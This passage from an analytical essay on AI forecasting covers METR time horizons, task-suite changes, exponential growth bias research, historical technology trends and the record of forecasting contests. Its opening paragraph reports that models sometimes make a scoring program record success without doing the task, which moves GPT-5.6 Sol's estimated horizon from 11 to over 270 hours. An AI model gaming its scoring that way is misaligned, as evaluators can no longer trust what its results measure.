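Cheating causes a different problem, and adding longer tasks won't necessarily solve it. Models sometimes find a way to make the scoring program record a success without doing what the task was meant to test. METR searches for such attempts with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, the time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The highest value is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. The scoring decision for one model therefore made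 nearly as much difference as the gap Naam found between benchmarks and work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

High reliability is hard to measure as well. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, because its 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. If Naam is right that OpenAI's 80% time horizon is lagging, that expectation may not hold for real work.

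### When a new set of tasks changes the slope

METR's researchers trusted their slope more than their individual estimates, but adding tasks can also change the slope if it affects some models' estimates more than others. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tests this by plotting the logarithms of models' new time horizons against those of their old ones, for seven models that METR scored on both its original task suite and the enlarged suite of January 2026.

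Costa found that the line through the points had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would have been 1 if the new tasks had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor. Instead, each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a rise of five doublings became a rise of six for the same models.

METR's doubling times changed by about that much. For the trend since 2024, the old suite gave a doubling time of 109 days. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 90 days, and METR obtained 89 with the new suite. This checks the arithmetic but isn't separate evidence, since both calculations use METR's scores. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that its new doubling time, measured over the longer trend, fell within the confidence interval of the old one. But that interval allowed for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two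 suites share most of theirs, so the change is larger than this comparison suggests.

Seven models are too few to estimate the effect well. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275, and he calculates that his test could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models scored on both suites. METR retests only some of its older models when it changes its tasks, so forecasters may be unable to tell whether the models or the tasks caused a shift of 10% or more in the doubling time.

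Having many other sources provides less of a check than it might seem. Costa's record of AI progress up to August 2026 contains 71 quantitative results, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon programme. He selected the record for his audit and does not present it as a complete survey. But the 52 results are not independent confirmations of a trend, because they rely on one collection of tasks and a flaw in those tasks can affect them all.

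Naam's question about real work also involves a change of tasks, and moving from METR's tasks to OpenAI's daily research is a much bigger change than adding tasks to a suite. If each doubling of the time horizon on the benchmark corresponds to a full doubling at work, the gap stays constant and real work crosses every threshold 20 months after the benchmark does. If it corresponds to only half a doubling, the time horizon at work doubles every eight months when the benchmark's doubles every four. Researchers would need to score a series of models on both kinds of task with the same method to find out which is closer, and OpenAI changed its method between September and November.

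## Whether people underestimate exponential growth

Even with a sound measure and a trend that continues, a forecaster can predict that the trend will cross a threshold later than it does. Schrittwieser blames intuition when he says that people fail to understand the exponential. Psychologists have studied the tendency to intuitively underestimate exponential growth since the 1970s, and call it exponential growth bias. Their experiments confirm that most people guess too low, but the size of the error depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question, and many people don't extend a straight line.

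### Five numbers and a guess

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate growing series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. The index grows about 2.7-fold every year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase of 93 would predict 613.

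Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the guesses in a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, restate. If a quantity starts at $\kappa$ and grows at a rate $\rho$ per period, its true value after $t$ periods is $\kappa(1+\rho)^t$. A biased person answers as if it were

$$b(t) = \alpha\,\kappa\,(1+\rho)^{\beta t}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

An unbiased person has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The number $\alpha$ raises every guess by the same factor, and $\beta$ is the share of the growth that the person takes into account. The formula predicts people's answers, whether or not they do this calculation in their heads.

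The model can also be used to work out how far away a crossing date seems. With $\alpha = 1$, a doubling time of $T$ feels like $T/\beta$. For most people in the 1975 experiment, $\beta$ was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. At 0.2, a threshold one year away seems five years away. The same value gives an estimate of about 400 for the index in 1980, below even the straight-line prediction.

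Showing people more of an exponential series did not improve their predictions of how it would continue, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

### Why the guesses were so low

Legal scholars, popular science writers and policy documents still cite the 1975 experiment, although critics have called its design seriously flawed. Later work by Wagenaar's group gives some reasons not to apply the experiment's numbers to other situations.

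One reason is that the task may have been too hard to measure people's ability to extrapolate. In the example, participants would have to look at numbers below 150 and name one above 20,000. Timmers and Wagenaar compared this to testing people's strength with a weight of 1,000 kg. Good and poor extrapolators had about the same $\beta$, and the good ones mainly picked larger numbers, whatever the growth rate. A $\beta$ of 0.2 may therefore mean only that hardly anyone could do the task. The result is still relevant to AI, because METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth a year.

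To make the task easier, Timmers and Wagenaar used series that fell instead of rising. The index above, for example, becomes 22,026, then 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and should reach 3 in 1980. The 35 students in Utrecht had 30 seconds for each of 21 series and were told not to use formal mathematics. The median $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students answered about correctly. Many people can apparently judge a constant factor fairly well when the answer is close to numbers they have already seen.

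The falling series also count against the idea that people extrapolate in straight lines. In the example, the index last fell by 694, and another fall of that size would take it below zero within a year. But the students underestimated how fast the series would fall. Researchers disagree about what people do instead. In *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, Keren (1984) defended the view that people recognise exponential growth but misjudge its rate, against Jones, who thought they fit a simpler kind of curve.

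Some of the students were asked for the year when a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980. Their answers were more accurate than the other group's predictions of levels would suggest. Even the student three-quarters of the way down the ranking said 1980 or 1982, depending on the size of the starting numbers. The series were falling, so the result may be too favourable, but it suggests that people judge crossing dates better than levels.

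A second experiment compared curves that speed up with curves that slow down. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 charts, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge of the chart first. Both would reach it at the same time. In 67% of the judgments, the students chose the curve that started fast and then slowed. They showed no such preference when the curves were gentlest, but when the curves were steep, they expected accelerating growth to reach the edge later. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim that people misjudge when a trend will cross a threshold.

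A low guess can also be sensible. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the processes people call exponential run into limits, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. Participants who have seen growth slow before may expect it to slow again. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but the students may not have fully believed that assumption.

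*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested whether people are reluctant to extend trends in general. It asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number, and varied the noise in the data and the scale of the vertical axis. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. A general reluctance to extend trends would have lowered their estimates for both. The result doesn't rule out that people trust straight lines but have learned to distrust steep curves.

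### Guesses with money at stake

An experiment on savings avoids several of these problems. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the values of two financial assets. They paid participants for accuracy, and because the questions were online, anyone could use a calculator or ask a friend.

Their model gives each person an accuracy $a$ between 0 and 1. At an interest rate $i$, the person believes that one dollar grows over $n$ periods to

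$$(1 + a\,i)^n + (1-a)\,i\,n$$

With $a = 1$ this is compound interest, and with $a = 0$ it is a straight line. About a third of the sample had $a = 0$, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. For example, $100 at 10% a year grows to $1,745 in 30 years. The median participant would expect $694, and someone who ignores compounding would expect $400.

Three-quarters of the sample answered correctly when there was only one period, and so no compounding, so the errors came mainly from compounding. Age and education made no difference. People with full accuracy had saved 55% to 90% more than people with none, after Levy and Tasoff controlled for income, education and age. This suggests the bias affects real decisions, though people may also learn about compound interest by saving.

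The two models give very different forecasts for AI. The table applies them to the growth from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to a working month, using a doubling time of 131 days and a start date of November 2025.

| How the forecaster judges growth | Wait | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Median accuracy on savings ($a = 0.6$) | 2.6 years | June 2028 |
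| Typical guess in 1975 ($\beta = 0.2$) | 8.9 years | October 2034 |
| Ignoring compounding ($a = 0$) | 10.9 years | October 2036 |

The median saver's error is nine months, less than half the 19-month gap between forecasts based on METR's different doubling times. For a typical person, then, choosing the wrong doubling time could matter more than misjudging exponential growth. For the third of people who ignore compounding, the error is nine years.

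These dates are approximate. Levy and Tasoff's formula depends on the length of the period, and the table assumes that people think in steps of one doubling. If they think in months, the median forecast is another three months later and the straight-line forecast more than three years later. People also make larger errors when growth is fast, and AI grows faster than savings.

### Growth rates and doubling times

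Schonger and Sele showed how much the wording matters. On 25 and 26 March 2020, in the first wave of Covid-19, they asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group read the daily percentage growth in cases, and the other read the doubling time. Both had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. The last column gives the $\beta$ that each median answer implies if $\alpha$ is 1.

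| Information given | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low | Implied $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | 0.63 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | 1.05 |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.39 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | 0.80 |

At the faster rate, the median answer was 1.5% of the correct number among students who read percentages and 26% among those who read doubling times. An answer of 26% is still far too low, but the second group's $\beta$ of 0.80 would make an estimate of the wait until a threshold only 25% too long, while the first group's 0.39 would make it about two and a half times too long. METR and most others who follow AI trends already report the more helpful doubling times, but company news about revenue or users usually reports percentages.

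The students did even worse when Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 in the group that read percentages and 82,000 in the group that read doubling times. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier analysis of the experiment, reports that among students who saw this question first, between two-thirds and three-quarters gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts.

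People may misjudge the gap between two AI trends in the same way, because doubling times of 89 and 131 days do not sound very different. Over three years, a time horizon grows about 5,100-fold at the first rate and about 330-fold at the second.

### Logarithmic scales and mathematical training

An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and people extrapolate straight lines well. Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic axis reduced how much people underestimated exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment, run during the pandemic, in which 122 people each saw 20 charts of a growing epidemic. Their predictions were far too low on ordinary axes, especially when the epidemic was already advanced, but close to correct on logarithmic axes.

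But many people misread such charts. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* describes a study by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues in which people made more errors with logarithmic axes when describing a graph, but more with ordinary axes when predicting from it. A short lesson reduced both kinds of error. Participants with more mathematical education did no better than the others before the lesson but gained more from it.

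Evidence is mixed on whether general mathematical training reduces the bias. Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics made smaller errors, but *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical education. Pictures don't always help either. Levy and Tasoff tried a simple graphical aid, and it had no effect on their participants.

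Writers on AI could also present growth as a falling series, as Timmers and Wagenaar did. A working month (167 hours) is about 31 times Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. Each time the leading horizon doubles, that ratio halves, to about 16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. Readers may find it easier to see that this ratio will soon reach 1 than that a five-hour horizon will soon reach 167 hours.

### Knowing about the bias

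People who know about exponential growth bias still show it. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought most of the others had answered the question about fast growth. In the group that read percentages, 83% thought the others had guessed too low, and 90% had guessed too low themselves. In the group that read doubling times, 91% thought the others had guessed too low, and 67% had done so themselves.

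People also trust their own guesses too much. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants for accuracy and found that they strongly overestimated how accurate their intuitive answers were. Participants were still willing to pay for a calculator, often far more than it was worth to them, and their offers hardly depended on how much it would help. A calculator corrects faulty arithmetic but does little for someone who doesn't realise that the growth compounds. Cordes and colleagues concluded that participants did not understand how these two sources of error combined.

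### From epidemics and savings to AI

The bias also appears outside made-up examples. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. The participants were recalling recent news, so people can get exponential growth wrong even when they don't have to forecast it.

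None of these experiments asked about AI, so we can only infer that exponential growth bias makes people expect AI to cross thresholds later than it will. That inference is reasonable for people who judge progress intuitively, such as those Schrittwieser describes. An experiment could test it by showing METR's measurements to one group as percentage growth, to another as doubling times, and to a third on a logarithmic plot, then asking each group when a model will reach a one-month time horizon. If the bias affects these forecasts, the group shown percentages should give the latest dates.

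There is much less reason to infer that forecasters who calculate underestimate exponential growth. METR's long trend gave forecasts that were too low because its slope was too shallow, and the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted did so because its ceiling was too low, but neither group assumed linear growth. Expert panels that underestimated the pace of AI progress may have done so for similar reasons, or because they distrusted the benchmarks. A forecast that turns out too low is therefore not by itself evidence of the bias.

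### Trends that look obvious afterwards

People who look back at a missed exponential trend are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by having participants read about an unfamiliar war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. He did not tell one group how the war ended. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the text.

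Participants who were told an outcome rated it much more likely than those who weren't. Without being told, participants put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those told that the British had won put it at more than one in two. Fischhoff then told other participants an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they still rated it too likely.

A chart of a completed trend likewise shows readers the outcome. In early February 2026, forecasters looking at METR's time horizons had at least two curves to choose from, because the S-curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted also passed close to the newest points in their data. Charts drawn today usually leave out that S-curve and show one smooth line climbing past Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who expected the time horizons to level off seems to have ignored the obvious.

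Hindsight can mislead in the other direction too. It now seems plain that companies could not have afforded to keep up the growth in training compute that OpenAI charted in 2018, so anyone who doubted that trend at the time gets credit for good judgment. Someone may have doubted METR's trend in 2025 for the same reason, rising costs, and yet now seems to have shown exponential growth bias.

Collections of famous exponential trends that people underestimated include only trends that continued, so we can't use them to estimate how often people predict a slowdown too early. For that, we need forecasts people made before the outcome was known, and we need to count the trends that broke as well as those that continued.

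## How long trends last in other technologies

Yearly records of technology costs partly meet both requirements. A researcher can hide the later years, forecast them from the earlier ones, and count every error, whether or not the trend continued. Two studies did this for dozens of technologies and found that trends usually continued, but that forecasts a decade or two ahead needed very wide error bars.

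### Six forecasting rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for predicting costs, using data on products from beer to memory chips. One rule generalises Moore's law and says that cost falls exponentially with time. Another, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, says that each doubling of total production cuts cost by the same percentage. In symbols,

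$$\text{Moore: } c = c_0\,e^{\mu t} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = c_1\,x^{-w}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one unit, $t$ is time, $x$ is the total produced so far, and $\mu$ is negative if the technology is improving.

The researchers fitted each rule to the data up to a given year, used it to predict later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it.

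The two leading rules for forecasting a technology's cost are Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. They are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls 10% a year while total production doubles every three years, cost also falls 27% per doubling. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction. If production slowed, Wright's law would predict slower progress, while Moore's law would predict the same rate as before. Forecasters face the same choice when they extend AI trends by date or by computing power.

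### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$. This is a random walk, so a bad year raises cost permanently, whereas in an ordinary trend line cost later returns to the line. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value of the logarithm and adds $\mu$ for each year ahead.

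Starting from the latest price was more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially for short-range forecasts. Starting from the latest model would have given an earlier date for month-long tasks than METR's 2025 forecast did, although a single time horizon is a much noisier measurement than a price.

If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates the slope from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

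$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the slope. The two are equal when $\tau = m$, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the slope is a larger source of expected error than future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested a formula for how much errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, using 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The forecasts reached up to 20 years ahead, and each was based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which the researchers attribute to good and bad years tending to come in runs. When they allowed for this, the formula fit the data. Errors also shrank as they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes. METR's measurements are an exception so far,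 because the trend fitted to the longer history was too shallow.

Farmer and Lafond used solar panel prices up to 2013, when a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their formula gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Median price per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.25 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

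The top of the range hardly moves because the uncertainty grows almost as fast as the expected savings. Even after 33 years of falling prices, the method gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives average prices for autumn 2026 of €0.114 per watt in Europe and $0.385 in the United States, where new import restrictions were about to start. Both prices are inside the range for 2026, the European one below the median and the American one above it.

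Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. For transistors, memory chips, hard disks and DNA sequencing, a typical yearly shock equaled six months to a year of progress. If time horizons were equally erratic, the formula would give a standard error of about 10 to 21 months for September 2027, the date when METR's trend since 2023 reaches a time horizon of one working month. Malo and colleagues' range for that date extends only about five months either way. The comparison is loose because task length is a different kind of quantity from price, but it suggests that ranges based on the fit alone are too narrow.

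### Solar power

Forecasters have done worse at predicting how much solar power countries will install. In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expected yearly additions to decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world added about 655 GW, about seven times the 2035 forecast. A review of every IEA World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, also described in pv magazine, found that the agency had mostly forecast total energy demand accurately but had largely underestimated solar.

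Falling costs drove solar's growth, and growing production helped lower costs further. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) adds that panels can be installed in every country and at almost any scale. A forecaster in 2018 could have known that panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and that solar supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity, and neither fact was a reason to expect additions of solar capacity to decline soon.

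People who extrapolated the trend made errors too. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, as it had for three decades, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That growth would have given it a share of about 11% in 2025. Solar met around 9% of electricity demand that year, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Electricity generation uses about 40% of primary energy, so solar's share of all energy was closer to 4%. After twelve years, the extrapolated share was about three times the actual share and three to four years ahead of it. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

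Growth in yearly solar additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In early 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF still expected 753 GW of installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November 2026, the firm had cut its forecast to 556 GW, 15% below the previous year's total.

China accounted for most of the cut. In June 2025 it replaced guaranteed prices with competitive auctions, and midday power prices collapsed in provinces that already had a lot of solar. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency mainly blames grids that can't carry the extra power, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time*. Jäger-Waldau estimates that factories could make more than twice as many panels as the world installed in 2025, so manufacturing capacity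 was not the obstacle. Growth ran into a limit when solar supplied 9% of the world's electricity because local grids could use only so much power at midday.

In its 2025 outlook, the IEA again forecast roughly flat solar additions, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The latest estimate for 2026 is within that range. This is weak evidence for the IEA's method, because a plateau forecast repeated every year will be right when a plateau comes. The plateau may also be brief. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects growth to return in 2027. The IEA expects additions of all renewables to fall 11% in 2026 after 21 record years but calls this a temporary slowdown, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026).

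### Birth rates

The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but a chart reproduced by Astral Codex Ten shows the actual rate continuing to decline after each new projection. In South Korea, births per woman fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024.

Much of the flattening came from an assumption about future fertility. The UN's 2008 projections, for example, assumed that fertility in every country would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's rate was already about 1.2, so the method implied that it would rise, although there was no sign of this in the data.

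Later marriage, longer education and the cost of housing and childcare helped push birth rates down. None of these implies a particular floor, and a forecaster could have known that 1.85 was a convention. But extending the decline indefinitely would also have been a mistake, partly because of how demographers measure fertility. The usual rate adds up one year's births per woman at each age. If mothers' average age rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate comes out about 10% too low, because women are postponing births. When the postponement stops, the rate recovers even if the number of children women have over their lifetimes stays the same.

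### Clock speed and transistor counts

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's fastest processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace they would have passed 2,000 GHz by 2024, but Intel's fastest chip that year reached 6.2 GHz.

The power that a transistor uses when it switches explains the break:

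$$P \propto C\,V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the transistor's capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each dimension, its capacitance fell by 30%. They could also lower the voltage by 30% and raise the clock speed by 40%. The transistor's power and area then both halved, so a square millimetre of chip produced no more heat than before.

By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because small transistors were leaking current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same step leaves each transistor using as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, chips would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Someone who knew the physics could have predicted the break a few years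 ahead, but the data on chip speeds showed little sign of it beforehand.

Transistor counts kept growing. Nvidia's leading graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004 and 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every 2.1 years. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to build more processing units that work in parallel. Programs whose work could be split among these units, such as AI training, kept getting much faster, while other programs gained far less.

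*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. It also notes that chip companies used Moore's law to plan their research, and that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years. Moore's law held partly because companies aimed for it and could afford the rising cost.

In 1975, Moore revised the doubling time he had predicted for transistor counts from one year to two. The Indian Express says Moore's law held for more than 50 years, which is true only if one overlooks this change. Over 50 years, doubling every two years gives about 33 million times fewer transistors than doubling every year.

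### Airspeed records

A Messerschmitt set an air speed record of 755 km/h in 1939, and the Lockheed YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in 1965. The record doubled about every 12 years over that period, as designers moved from propellers to jets and then to more powerful jets. Lockheed's SR-71 raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten that.

A forecaster in 1965 could have calculated that the trend in aircraft speed had to end by about 2002. Three more doublings would have brought aircraft to about 28,000 km/h, which is fast enough to orbit the Earth. The trend ended much sooner, although faster flight was physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached more than nine times the speed of sound in 2004.

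The trend ended mainly because few customers wanted to pay for faster aircraft, which burn more fuel and need materials that withstand more heat. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's spying, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted that the trend would end. But Alexander's duration rule, which uses only how long a trend has lasted, would have given a 70-year-old trend a 97% chance of lasting two more years.

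### When extrapolation worked

These cases suggest five conditions under which extending a trend is reasonable.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever drives the trend keeps growing or improving | Transistor counts, as companies paid for costlier factories | Clock speed, once voltages stopped falling |
| The ceiling is far away | Solar power in 2018 | Solar power in parts of China by 2025 |
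| New methods can replace exhausted ones | Aircraft engines up to the 1960s | Clock speed after 2004 |
| People still want more | Transistor counts | Airspeed after 1976 |
| The measure keeps its meaning | Solar panel prices, approximately | Birth rates while women postponed having children |

A trend can continue for a while after one condition fails, but each failure gives a specific reason to expect the trend to slow. The IEA and the UN lacked such a reason, or assumed one, and for many years they predicted that trends would level off sooner than they did. Gelsinger could point to heat, calculate how fast it was rising and say roughly when it would become intolerable. Alexander asks people who expect AI to level off for the same kind of model.

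The ceiling on a trend is easy to misjudge. The solar market reached a local limit before the obvious one, world electricity demand. The share of code written by AI could likewise stop rising before it reaches 100%.

How a quantity is measured can also matter when a trend bends. Estimates of solar additions in 2025 range from 655 to 697 GW. Some countries report the capacity of the panels, while others report the capacity of the grid connection, which can be half as large. Analysts also disagree about whether additions have fallen before. SolarPower Europe calls the expected drop in 2026 the first in over 20 years, but Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData calls it the first since 2018.

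Of the five conditions, AI seems to do worst on the two about what drives the trend and how it is measured. Growth in computing power, which drives the trend, may slow from about 2028, and the time horizons used to measure it depend on METR's choice of tasks.

### The trends that people forget

These four cases can't show how often trends continue either, because the trends are well known for lasting a long time, proving official forecasts badly wrong or ending abruptly.

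Systematic studies reduce survivorship bias but don't remove it. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, and a product that failed early rarely has such a record. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not reliably fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from each technology's full record, so they could have dropped a technology that improved for several years and then got more expensive. A forecaster in those early years would have had no reason to exclude it. Even among the remaining 53, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

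Such a selection can leave out cases like nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast based on nuclear production growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic. Experts also underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades.

Selection bias affects AI as well, because METR's time horizon became famous after it had risen steadily for years. Error rates from a database that leaves out failures probably understate how far off an extrapolation of the time horizon could be.

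## How forecasts of AI capability turned out

Dated forecasts about AI models have a much shorter record than those about solar panels or transistors, and most of the useful AI forecasts date from after 2020. Panels of experts and skilled forecasters mostly underestimated progress, sometimes by years. People who already believed in rapid progress came closer, though they overestimated it on some tests.

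### Contests from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four tests and offered a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, of which the best model at the time solved 6.9%. The median forecaster expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%, but he assumed the forecasters were right. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022.

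The forecasters had in effect expected the odds of solving a problem to double about once a year for four years. Nearly all of that growth happened in ten months. Models also beat the forecasts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and on a test of video recognition. They fell short only on a test of recognising images altered to mislead them. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he talked to had also expected too little progress.

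The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could have known about Minerva. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened.

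| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and the median expert predicted 60 times as much. A general tendency to underestimate growth can't explain errors in both directions. The participants may have trusted official targets for carbon capture and distrusted enthusiasm about AI, though the published results don't show their reasons.

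### Underestimates by an expert panel

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

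The panel underestimated the models, but probably by less than the five years of progress this result suggests, because the test was tiny. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that those models had not. A model that solves five of 15 problems could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The question is also settled by the best score on any set of problems, so one lucky result is enough.

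In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested an early version of the model in March, so the panel had misjudged existing models as well as future ones.

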